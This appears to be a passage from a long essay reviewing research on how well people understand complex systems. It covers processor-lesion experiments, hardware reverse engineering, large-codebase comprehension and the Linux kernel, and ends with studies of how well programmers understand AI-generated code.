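Neuroscientists learn about the brain partly from damage to it, so Jonas and Kording damaged a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each affected two games, and 186 affected only one. The rest, about 45%, made no difference. The researchers describe this as removing transistors, but they fixed each one permanently on. A missing transistor would never let current through, so removal might have given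 different numbers.

Some of the 186 transistors belong to general circuits such as adders, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. For example, if *Pitfall* were the only one of the three games that subtracted before drawing its first picture, a transistor needed for subtraction would seem specific to *Pitfall*, even though thousands of other programs might need it too.

Other methods gave results that resembled findings about brains and were just as hard to interpret. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some brain cells respond to certain images, but none of the five Jonas and Kording present is directly involved in setting the brightness. Activity in each region of the chip also had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation. Pairs of transistors seemed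 almost unrelated, yet treating 64 transistors as independent gave very poor predictions of how they switched as a group.

Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, a special register that holds results. But for *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for *Donkey Kong*, it wrongly suggested that two independent parts of the decoder communicate.

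The most successful analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six signals. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals that engineers already understand. Some of the six matched the processor's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are real parts of the design, but a person who knew about them would still not know how the processor adds.

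The researchers also had a complete and accurate record of the chip's wiring, which no neuroscientist has for a human brain. An automatic method used patterns in the wiring to sort the transistors in one region into types, such as those that store data and those that control the registers, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor. The wiring record doesn't show which transistors form an adder, or that eight voltages together represent a number. The designers knew this, but the chip works without labels that would tell other people.

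### Objections to the experiment

The researchers collected a lot of data without first guessing what the chip might contain. Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, argue that a hypothesis about the chip's function would have helped. Someone who suspected the chip did arithmetic could have predicted that it contained one-digit adders and looked for them. Jonas and Kording say much the same in their own discussion.

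Engineers have had more success by searching for familiar parts. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* describes software that takes a netlist (a list of a circuit's components and the connections between them) and looks for known kinds of unit, such as adders, counters and groups of registers. The software identified the function of 45% to 93% of the gates in several test circuits, and 68% in a chip design with more than 375,000 logic elements. A complete wiring record can therefore be very informative to people who know what engineers usually build, but neuroscientists have no comparable catalogue of parts for the brain.

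Krauss and Schilling, who study tinnitus, want researchers to build working models of what the brain might be doing and compare them with the brain itself. They don't think testing one guess after another is enough.

Comparing games was also an odd way to study a processor, because *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* mainly in its program, which isn't part of the processor. Jonas and Kording accept that damaging transistors would have taught them more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the processor was running. But neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one kind of computation, so the games were a fair imitation of their usual experiments.

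Brains also differ from processors in many ways. For instance, they do far more in parallel, and their cells vary much more than transistors do. Jonas and Kording reply that they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on something more complicated.

A bigger weakness is that the experimenters already knew how the processor works and judged whether the results amounted to understanding. They didn't give the results to people who had never seen the design and ask them to explain or repair the chip. The experiment is good evidence that these methods, as usually applied, don't reveal a design, but it is not evidence that the design is beyond human understanding. The experimenters themselves attribute the failure to the methods.

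### Working out a circuit from its behaviour

Even very small circuits can be hard to work out. Lee and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *A theory of reverse engineering and its application to Boolean systems*, showed students which settings of two switches turned on a light and asked them to draw wiring that would do the same. The easiest problem required both switches to be up, another required at least one, and the hardest required exactly one, as with a hall light that has a switch at each end.

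The students had seven minutes for each problem. Of 18 Princeton undergraduates, 89% solved "both", 61% solved "at least one" and 28% solved "exactly one". The pattern was the same for twelve others who worked with real switches, bulbs and wires. Eleven solved the easiest problem, five the next and two the hardest.

Most people know what a hall light does, so the students struggled only with how it works. Whether one switch turns the light on or off depends on the position of the other, so nobody can solve the problem by wiring one switch and then adding the other. Lee and Johnson-Laird note that people find "exactly one" easier than "at least one" in tests of logical reasoning, which suggests that the concept of "exactly one" isn't the obstacle.

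A further experiment with three switches had an even clearer result. All 20 participants solved a circuit that needed all three switches to be up, but 11 solved one that needed switch A to be up along with B or C or both. The second problem can be split in two, because A must be up and the rest is the two-switch "at least one" problem.

Another circuit also turned on the light for three of the eight possible settings, but didn't split in this way. The light came on if A was up and B and C were in the same position, or if A was down, B was up and C was down. Only one person solved it in the ten minutes allowed. Nobody solved a similar circuit in which five settings turned on the light.

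Lee and Johnson-Laird connect this to Simon's idea of near-decomposability, since people do well when they can divide a system into parts and badly when the parts depend on one another. The interdependent circuits also needed nearly twice as many wires, which may account for some of the difficulty. Lee and Johnson-Laird reply that interdependence always makes a circuit more complicated, so this difference is unavoidable.

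Three switches and a light make four variables, about as many as Halford and colleagues think people can relate at once. This experiment didn't directly test that limit, though, because participants could make drawings and had to invent a circuit as well as understand the pattern.

The people Lee and Johnson-Laird asked to think aloud nearly always started with one setting that turned on the light, drew a circuit for it and tried to extend the circuit to the other settings. Practice with switches didn't noticeably help people solve equivalent problems about water pipes.

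A computer program that added six wires at random found a circuit for "both" 13 times in 20,000 attempts. It succeeded 4,881 times when the researchers added sensible rules, such as never wiring a terminal to itself and always using both switches. For "exactly one", the same rules raised its successes only from zero to six.

### Reverse engineers at work

People who reverse engineer real chips usually have the wiring and want to know what it does. They might be looking for a hidden malicious circuit or checking whether a rival has copied a design. According to Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2017) in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, a netlist recovered from a chip lacks the meaningful names, module boundaries and module hierarchy that the original designers had. Fyrbiak and colleagues think that analysts with enough resources will always succeed, so the question is how long it takes.

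Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, measured how well eight students who had done well on a 14-week course could reverse engineer a circuit. Each student received a netlist with 4,653 components and no names, and had to remove a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a company prove that someone has copied its circuit. They also had a paper explaining how the watermark worked and software for viewing and searching the netlist.

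All eight students succeeded, taking 254 minutes on average, with a range of 169 to 398 minutes. A professional with five years' experience took 162 minutes. The students spent more than half their time checking 50 suspicious components to find the 30 that carried the watermark.

The students inspected an average of 123 components by hand, less than 3% of the circuit, and used short programs to search and change the rest. They could do the job without understanding most of it. Becker and colleagues say that reverse engineers who work on large netlists usually have a narrow goal like this one, so their success doesn't mean anyone understands the whole chip.

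Seven of the students also took a working memory test, and those with higher scores tended to finish sooner. The fastest student had the highest score, 126, and the slowest scored 108, on a scale where the average is 100. Both had trouble reading data out of the components, but the faster student solved this in 10 minutes and the slower one took about 70. Becker and colleagues suggest that a better working memory may have helped the faster student divide up the task and recall relevant training.

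This is weak evidence, because the student with the lowest score didn't fit the pattern and the group was too small for a statistical test. Wiesen and others later analysed the work of eight students and one expert in more detail, and concluded that both expertise and intelligence may matter.

If working memory does limit reverse engineers, companies could use that limit to protect their chips. *Towards Cognitive Obfuscation* (2019) argues that designers of such protection have ignored human abilities, although analysts have to make sense of a netlist partly by hand. Becker and colleagues suggest building circuits that force an analyst to combine several strategies at once, but they didn't test the idea.

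### Larger studies with ReverSim

Experts in this work are rare and seldom available for experiments, so the same research group built ReverSim, a simplified version of the task that runs in a web browser. Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2025) describe three studies with it in *REVERSIM*. Each task shows a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with three switches. The participant has to set the switches so that every lamp lights and no current reaches a danger sign. There are only eight possible settings, but participants lose points and time for wrong answers, which encourages them to reason about the circuit instead of guessing.

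Fourteen professionals tried ReverSim and found it similar to the manual part of their work. Many of them worked backwards from the outputs, as they do with real circuits. Some pointed out that a real netlist can have millions of gates, and that they would first use software to narrow it down. But Becker and colleagues cite a recent study in which Klix and others automated much of their analysis of a commercial product and still had to inspect even fairly small circuits by hand.

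The main study began with 109 people, most of whom knew very little about circuits. The table shows results for the 73 who had enough time to attempt every task.

| Lamps and danger signs in the circuit | Solved at first attempt | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 74–84% | 22–23 seconds |
| Two | 25–66% | 81–124 seconds |
| Three | 23–36% | 153–210 seconds |

The circuits with more outputs also had more gates, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Success varied a lot even among the four circuits with two outputs. Becker and colleagues suspect that the layout, the number of connections and the types of gate matter too.

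People who were quicker at a test of connecting numbers in order tended to solve more tasks, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. On the one task where the researchers compared speeds, the correlation was only about 0.2 among those who got it right first time. The number test measures processing speed, and the researchers didn't test working memory, so the possible link from the 2020 study remains unconfirmed.

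A further 47 people with more experience did better overall. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues found that the experienced group did especially well on the two hardest ordinary circuits and relatively badly on two circuits with a disguised gate, which was either illegible or had a misleading symbol. The researchers think experienced people may recognise familiar patterns, which saves effort until a circuit breaks the pattern. Chess masters similarly lose most of their advantage when the pieces are in random positions. However, the evidence is limited because it comes from only two circuits of each kind.

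Eye tracking could help test this explanation by recording which gates people examine and which they skip. *I see an IC* (2024) combines eye tracking with ReverSim.

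## How far programmers understand large software

Programmers usually have names, comments and a division into modules to guide them, which people who reverse engineer chips lack. The difficulty for programmers is the amount of code. Program comprehension, the process of working out what code does and why, almost never covers every line of a large program.

### Reading up and guessing down

A programmer who reads bottom-up starts with individual statements and groups them into chunks. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives an example from an operating system. Some lines take a job from a queue, start it running, watch the clock and remove the job when its time is up. A reader who recognises this can replace them with the label "round-robin scheduler". The reader then groups that label with others, for the code that creates jobs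 and the code that resolves deadlocks, into a larger chunk called "process management".

A programmer who works top-down starts with a guess about the program and looks for code that would confirm it. Someone who expects a payroll program to sort the employees might look for a procedure named Sort, or for a loop that swaps two items. Researchers call such clues beacons. They save a lot of reading, though a procedure named Sort may also do things other than sorting.

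Guessing works best for programmers who know what to expect. Soloway, Adelson and Ehrlich found that experts did much better on code that followed familiar patterns than on code that didn't, much as chess masters do better with positions from real games.

### Four professionals at work

Most experiments on program comprehension use a few lines of code. In *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999) instead watched four professionals track down bugs in programs of at least 40,000 lines. Each professional thought aloud for about two hours. The researchers sorted what the professionals said and did into 1,485 actions at three levels: the code itself, the procedure it carries out, and the subject the program deals with, such as communication between computers.

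The programmers divided their actions fairly evenly among the code (38%), the procedure (29%) and the subject (33%). They switched between these levels 562 times, or once every two or three actions. The programmer who knew little about his program's subject spent only 14% of his actions on it, while the one who knew both the subject and the code spent 47%. The programmer who switched most often, 192 times, knew the subject well but had never seen the code.

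Together, the four programmers voiced 206 guesses about their programs. They confirmed 83 aloud and rejected 15, and they dropped the others or never mentioned them again. Dropping guesses may be sensible if each open question takes up working memory, but it also means that a programmer can finish a repair while still believing several things about the program that nobody has checked.

Littman and colleagues had found earlier that programmers who read a program systematically were better at modifying it than those who read only what they seemed to need. Vans and colleagues consider systematic reading unrealistic for large programs, which they say can only be partly understood. Reading 40,000 lines, a small program by current standards, would take nearly three working weeks at ten seconds a line. In *GazePrinter* (2026), Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues likewise expect people to read a short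 program from the bottom up, but to read a large one as needed or with a mix of strategies.

### What a team knows about its system

Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers about what it means to understand a whole system, then surveyed 56 professionals, including eight of the interviewees. The interviewees distinguished knowing what a component does from knowing how it does it. Some also described knowledge that the code doesn't contain. A reader can see, for instance, whether a file system waits for the disk before doing anything else, but may not be able to tell why its author chose that. If the author has left and the documents are missing or out of date, the reason is lost. One interviewee said people could still fix bugs in parts of his project even though nobody understood the reasoning behind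 those parts.

Knowing each component is not enough either. One manager described a tracking system that performed badly because its camera exposure didn't adjust properly to changes in light. The fix was to improve the exposure, so someone who studied only the tracking code would have missed the cause.

Levy and Feitelson conclude that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code, and contrast this with von Mayrhauser and Vans's view that the two are ends of a continuum. In Levy and Feitelson's account, people understand a system mainly through its structure, the flow of data and control, and the reasons for its design. One interviewee claimed that they needn't know how to program, but others pointed out that hidden details eventually leak and have to be understood. The researchers probably disagree partly because they studied different tasks. The four professionals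 in the 1999 study had to find a bug, which forced them down into the code, whereas the interviewees were describing what it is like to know a system well.

Interviewees most often estimated that about 20% of a team has this kind of knowledge, for teams ranging from a few people to several dozen. The share could be more than half in teams of up to four. At one company where each team built features across the whole system, about half the developers could handle complicated system-wide problems. These are impressions from senior people at a handful of companies, and nobody tested whether the remaining developers lacked this knowledge. If senior people misjudge how much seniority matters, they probably overestimate it, so the true share who understand the system could be higher.

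Many of the interviewees said they tried to understand as little as possible. They would trust a popular package without looking inside it, or change some code and run the tests to see whether anything broke. One called tests an "automation of understanding", but they are closer to the clerk's printed table of sums. They show that certain cases still work, which is often all a programmer needs to know.

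### How much working time comprehension takes

For decades, the claim that programmers spend half their time understanding code rested largely on anecdotes. Xia, Bao and colleagues tested it in *Measuring Program Comprehension* by recording what 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies did on their computers over two weeks. The recordings covered 3,148 working hours on seven projects. Their software logged activity in programming tools, web browsers and document editors, then classified the time as comprehension, navigation, editing or other.

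Comprehension took about 58% of developers' time on average. Senior developers spent a smaller share on it than junior ones, and people maintaining a released product spent a larger share than people building a new one. Glamorous Toolkit's *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out* points out that navigation, such as following links and searching for code, took a further 24%. If navigation is counted as part of comprehension, the total is above 80%.

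Earlier studies had produced quite different figures. Ko and colleagues found about 35% in an experiment with ten people. Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, found 70%, but more than 85% of their data came from three PhD students. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) cite studies with figures from 52% to 70%.

The 58% is the best of these figures, but Xia and colleagues had to infer comprehension from signs such as a drifting mouse pointer, and a person whose pointer drifts may not be thinking about the code. The percentage also leaves out meetings and idle periods. The developers averaged about 40 recorded hours in ten working days, so 58% comes to a little over two hours of comprehension a day. Even an accurate measure of the time people spend trying to understand code would not show how much of it they end up understanding.

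### Code in the brain scanner

Brain imaging can show which mental resources people use when they read code. Programming is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain system for it, so programmers have to use existing ones. Two candidates are the language system and the multiple demand system, a set of areas on both sides of the brain that becomes active in many kinds of difficult task, including tests of working memory.

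For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 adults who knew the programming language Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a language of picture blocks for young children. Participants had to predict the result of a short program or of the same procedure described in words. This let the researchers separate reading code from solving the problem it describes.

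The multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to the matching descriptions, even though people generally took longer over the descriptions. The language system responded less to code than to the descriptions, and no more to ScratchJr code than to meaningless words. Using Japanese variable names in some of the Python programs made no difference to the language system's response, even in people who knew no Japanese.

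The researchers also gave everyone a hard memory task, remembering the positions of eight squares shown two at a time. They found no brain area specialised for code. Three areas in the left frontal lobe responded more to Python problems than to the memory task, but this seemed to come from the problems themselves and not from reading code, and it didn't happen with ScratchJr.

A companion study by Liu and colleagues, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, reached a similar conclusion with a different comparison. People either worked through real code or looked at scrambled code that they later had to recognise. Real code produced the stronger response in the frontal and parietal areas, which suggests that reading code takes more than storing symbols. This fits Halford and colleagues' distinction between holding information and relating it.

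Behavioural evidence gives some support to the idea that programmers rely on general abilities. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used Centaur, a language model trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments, to predict people's answers in nine studies of program comprehension. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than those of the model it was built from, even though its training had covered much simpler tasks. They also note that some other brain studies found activity in language areas, so the question remains open.

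If reading code depends on the same general system as a hard memory task, programmers have no separate store that would let them avoid the usual limits of working memory. But brain scans don't measure how many variables a programmer is holding in mind, and a strong response could reflect attention or planning as much as a full working memory. The programs were only a few lines long, and most participants had just a few years' experience. Ivanova and colleagues think that brain areas specialised for code might appear after many years of programming, and that large programs may draw on other parts of the brain.

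### Rules of seven and ten

Some coding rules are justified by the limits of working memory. The Linux kernel's style guide says that a function shouldn't have more than five to ten local variables, because a human brain can generally keep track of about seven things. But neither Miller's estimate of seven nor the later estimate of about four determines how many variables a function may have, since a reader seldom needs them all at once. A function with ten variables in five unrelated pairs could be easy to follow, while one with five variables that all affect each other could be very hard.

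Another common rule limits a function's cyclomatic complexity, a measure that Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. For a single function, it is the number of decisions plus one, so a function with one loop and two "if" statements scores four. McCabe suggested a limit of ten, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". He made an exception for long lists of separate cases. For example, a function that returns the name of a month might score 12 or more but is easy to understand.

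The score has some use in testing because it is the number of independent paths through a function that programmers need to try. There is little evidence that it measures how hard code is to understand. It counts a loop and an "if" equally, but Levy and Feitelson cite an experiment by Ajami and colleagues in which people found loops harder. Lehmen and colleagues report that studies have consistently found only weak relationships, at best, between such complexity scores and how people perform. Code length may explain part of any relationship. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension and may have distorted previous results.

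Length isn't a reliable guide either. In *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements*, Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka (2026) analysed an experiment in which 14 students had two and a half minutes to answer a question about each of 16 short programs. A question might ask for the value of a variable the second time a certain line runs. The table shows five of the programs. The totals vary because the researchers left out faulty recordings.

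| What the program does | Lines | Students who answered correctly in time |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses a string of letters | 12 | 13 of 14 |
| Looks for one string inside another | 23 | 12 of 12 |
| Finds a common multiple and divisor | 15 | 1 of 11 |
| Solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 24 | 0 of 13 |
| Lists all permutations | 37 | 7 of 14 |

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The usual program for it has one decision, for a complexity score of two, but it calls itself, and each call starts another before it has finished. To trace it, a reader has to remember a different set of values for the same few variables in every unfinished call. This requires many temporary bindings, and Oberauer thinks working memory is limited in how many it can hold. The results show that the number of lines or decisions can be a poor measure of the work a reader has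 to do. They don't show that nobody can understand the Tower of Hanoi program, because the students were near-beginners and the researchers had made the harder programs difficult to finish in the time.

Limits on size and complexity may still be worthwhile if they make programmers look for a better way to divide the code. But a programmer can meet any such limit by cutting a function into pieces that make no sense on their own. Parnas showed that small modules can still be impossible to understand one at a time.

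### What leaves with the programmers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program. People who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, say why each part is the way it is, and see how to fit in a change. Naur thought programmers couldn't put all of their theory into documents. He called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs.

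His main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A second group wanted to extend a good compiler written by the first, to handle a slightly larger language and run on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group, but several of its important proposals ignored the compiler's existing facilities and would have ruined its simple structure with patches. The first group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

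This is a single story from someone arguing for a thesis, and the second group may just have been less skilled. But in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) describes a similar case from her own teaching. A team of students had been adding features quickly until, in the eighth week, simple changes started breaking things in unexpected places. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey says the team had lost its theory, although all its members were still there, and she calls this loss cognitive debt.

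Naur doesn't say how much of the theory any one person has. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) interviewed people on 17 large projects and found that knowledge of the field a program served was thinly spread, and that often only a few people had enough of it to shape the design. Storey cites their study as evidence that no single developer understands all of a large system, and argues that a team needs only enough shared understanding to make changes safely. In that case, a developer who leaves usually takes only part of the theory, and the effect depends on whether anyone else knew that part.

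Programmers also lose their theory of a program while staying in the same job. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with files they had worked on. Familiarity faded with time, partly following the forgetting curves psychologists have measured for memorised lists. It also depended on how often the developers had edited a file and how much of it they had written. The developers rated themselves, so the study measures how well they thought they remembered, but it still suggests that keeping a program's author on staff is not enough to preserve understanding of it.

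Avelino and colleagues (2016) tried to count how many people would have to leave a project before it was in serious trouble. They used the project's history to identify each file's main authors, then removed the most prolific authors one by one until more than half the files had no author left. The number of people removed is called the "truck factor", from the idea that they might be hit by a truck. It was one or two in 65% of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

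Writing a file is different from understanding it, since its author may have forgotten the code and a careful reviewer may understand it. When the researchers asked developers about the estimates for their own projects, only 53% of the answers expressed even partial agreement.

The aftermath of such departures is a better test of Naur's view. In a 2019 study of 1,932 popular projects, Avelino and colleagues found 315 that had lost their main developers. New developers took over 128 of these, or 41%, and kept them going. So projects often don't survive the loss, but Naur was too pessimistic if he meant that newcomers can never revive a program. He could reply that survival proves little, since the compiler in his example also survived for ten years while its design deteriorated. Avelino and colleagues didn't examine whether the new developers understood the old design or merely patched the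 code.

### The Linux kernel

In the 1970s, one person could read a whole operating system kernel. John Lions, who taught at the University of New South Wales, printed the source code of an early Unix kernel for his students, with a commentary. The code had fewer than 10,000 lines. The Linux kernel has 32.4 million, more than 3,000 times as many.

Some of those lines matter more than others. Levy and Feitelson mention a programmer, Kulkarni, who set out to understand a system of 500,000 lines and found that about 25,000 of them, or 5%, were critical to understanding the rest. If the same share applied to Linux, the critical part would be about 1.6 million lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than two working years, during which a new version of the kernel would come out every nine or ten weeks. The 5% is only a guess for Linux, and the real share may be smaller because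 the kernel's many device drivers are fairly independent of one another.

The developers deal with this by dividing the kernel up. A file called MAINTAINERS has more than 2,000 entries, each for a part such as a driver or a file system. An entry typically lists who maintains the part and which files it includes. A programmer sends a change to the maintainer of the relevant part. If the maintainer accepts it, the change goes to Linus Torvalds, often through the maintainer of a larger area. Torvalds started Linux in 1991 and decides what enters the main version. He mostly accepts changes in batches from people he trusts. According to the kernel's documentation, he personally chose 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one 2011 version, or about 1.2%.

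The maintainer of a network card's driver should know the card, the driver's code and the reasons for its odder features. They also need to know how a driver must work with the kernel's networking code, and the general rules for using memory and sharing data between tasks that run at the same time. They don't need to know how any file system works. Torvalds and the maintainers of large areas of the kernel know more about how the parts fit together, but they can't know the details of every driver, and they wouldn't have the hardware to test some of them.

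The divisions are less firm than the list suggests. Linux developers keep the kernel's interface to ordinary programs stable, but they freely change the interfaces between its parts. Whoever changes one of these is expected to fix all the code the change breaks, which may include hundreds of drivers they have never read. This is usually possible because the fixes follow a pattern. Similarly, the students who removed a watermark from a circuit edited thousands of components after inspecting only a few.

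Linux is much less vulnerable to developers leaving than most projects. Avelino and colleagues estimated its truck factor at 57 in 2016, one of the highest they found. But that estimate is for the whole kernel, and a driver with one maintainer can still lose the only person who understands it. The kernel's MAINTAINERS file marks parts that nobody maintains as "Orphan".

Nobody has found a good way to show people the whole kernel at once. Hawes and colleagues drew 1.4 million lines of it as a map with continents, lakes and bays. Kuang and colleagues report that the five programmers who tried the map didn't always find things where they expected them.

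Some properties of the kernel depend on more than one part, and developers rely partly on tools to check them. To stop two tasks from changing the same data at once, a task takes a lock and makes others wait until it has finished. If one part of the kernel takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, each may look correct to its maintainer. But if both run at the same time, they can deadlock, each waiting for the other. With thousands of locks, no person can keep track of every order in which the code takes them, so the kernel includes a checker that developers can switch on while testing. It records the order in which code takes locks as it runs, so it misses code that hasn't run, but it can warn of a conflict even if the two tasks have never deadlocked.

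## How well people understand code written by AI

Someone who writes a program by hand has to decide what each line should do, and usually has to track down the causes of their own mistakes. In doing so, they come to understand at least part of the program, even if they didn't set out to. Storey argues that this happens even with messy code, because writing it takes effort.

AI now does much of the coding. Many programmers use coding agents, programs that use a large language model to edit a project's files in response to requests in ordinary language. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of working in which the AI writes most of the code, while the person mainly makes requests and reviews the results. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, October 2026) reports on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do.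 About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. The second group may find it especially hard to judge the code they get.

### Cognitive debt

Storey used the term cognitive debt for a whole team's loss of understanding. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to work on it, now or later. The size of the debt depends on the work. A developer who only uses a payment module may not need to know how it works, but will need to know if they have to change how it handles refunds.

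Technical debt, an older term, is the extra future work caused by shortcuts in the code itself, such as copying the same calculation into five places. AI can reduce technical debt by tidying code, but if nobody reads the tidier version, cognitive debt may grow. Storey also describes intent debt, a lack of written records of what a program is for and why people made certain decisions.

Cognitive debt is also different from loss of skill, although some researchers use the term for both. An expert who accepts a thousand lines of code without reading them doesn't understand that code, but could still study it. A programmer who can no longer read code without help has trouble understanding any program.

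### Planted errors in short programs

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people understood code they had just generated. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew Java. Each wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. One program removed a line break from the end of a text, one turned percentages into grades and one calculated invoices.

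Participants didn't know that their understanding would be tested later. Once their programs had passed the researchers' tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. For the third task, participants got a finished program with five errors. They had to find the errors by reading alone.

| | Own code | Code generated with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
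| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found (adjusted) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People were about 20% faster with their own code than with generated code and found about 11% more errors, or roughly 3.5 out of four instead of 3.2. Oertel and colleagues' main statistical test compared the time per error found, adjusted for the task, the order and each person's experience. By this measure, people were about 22% faster with their own code. A difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if authorship made no difference (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the advantage could be substantial or almost nothing.

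The comparison with unseen code gave a much clearer result. People needed about half as long per error in code they had generated as in code they had never seen. A language model had also written two of the three unseen programs, so the advantage probably came from writing the requests, judging the answers and fitting the code together.

The test partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those in the generated code. These memories fade, so the advantage of having written the code might be smaller a few months later.

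The AI assistant cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half. People who used it spent half a minute longer looking for errors and missed about a third of an error more on average. For programs this small, the time saved may outweigh these drawbacks unless the missed error is serious.

Some people lost more understanding than others. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each person's final program came from the AI and how much of their requests they had copied from the task description. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find errors, and those who scored high on both took especially long. Low engagement may harm understanding, but it is also possible that people who found the task difficult relied more on the AI.

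Participants had some idea of how well they understood their programs, since those who rated themselves higher tended to find errors faster. But the screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how they checked generated code and how they checked their own. Ten people admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, including one who said "That's a problem for my future self" after stopping as soon as the tests passed.

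### When an agent edits the files

The people in that experiment had to move code from a chat window into their program, but an agent does this for the user. Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only generic examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

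The students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given change would do. The agent users had finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions.

All the students then had to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent started with better programs but did only slightly better on this task. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent tended to do worse. With an agent, beginners produced programs as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood them less well, so a teacher or employer could not have told the two groups apart from the programs alone.

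Qiao and colleagues studied changes to an existing program instead. Fifteen graduate students added features to a web application of 3,818 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot they finished the first part in about half the time and passed 7.2 of 13 tests on average, up from 4.2. But they understood the application no better, scoring 7.3 out of 15 on questions about it, compared with 7.9 earlier, a difference that could easily be chance. Because they used Copilot second, they had already spent up to half an hour in the same application, which should have helped them. One student passed nine tests but got no marks for predicting what would happen if someone removed part of the code.

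*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 people, also found no major difference in understanding between those with and without AI. But according to Oertel and colleagues' summary, people who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to understand the code or apply what they had done to a new task.

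These results conflict less than they seem to. Oertel's and Balepur's groups asked people about code they had written or generated. Qiao and colleagues mostly asked students about code somebody else had written, whether or not the students had used Copilot. Each new feature took only about 75 lines, and writing those by hand may teach a student little about the other 3,700. The two experiments that found no overall difference were also the smallest, and experiments of that size often miss moderate effects.

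### How people use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured how much developers learned rather than how well they understood a particular program. They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and all of them then took a quiz without AI.

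The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The biggest gap was in questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. Similarly, five people in Oertel's experiment said their own mistakes had taught them where to look.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

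| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

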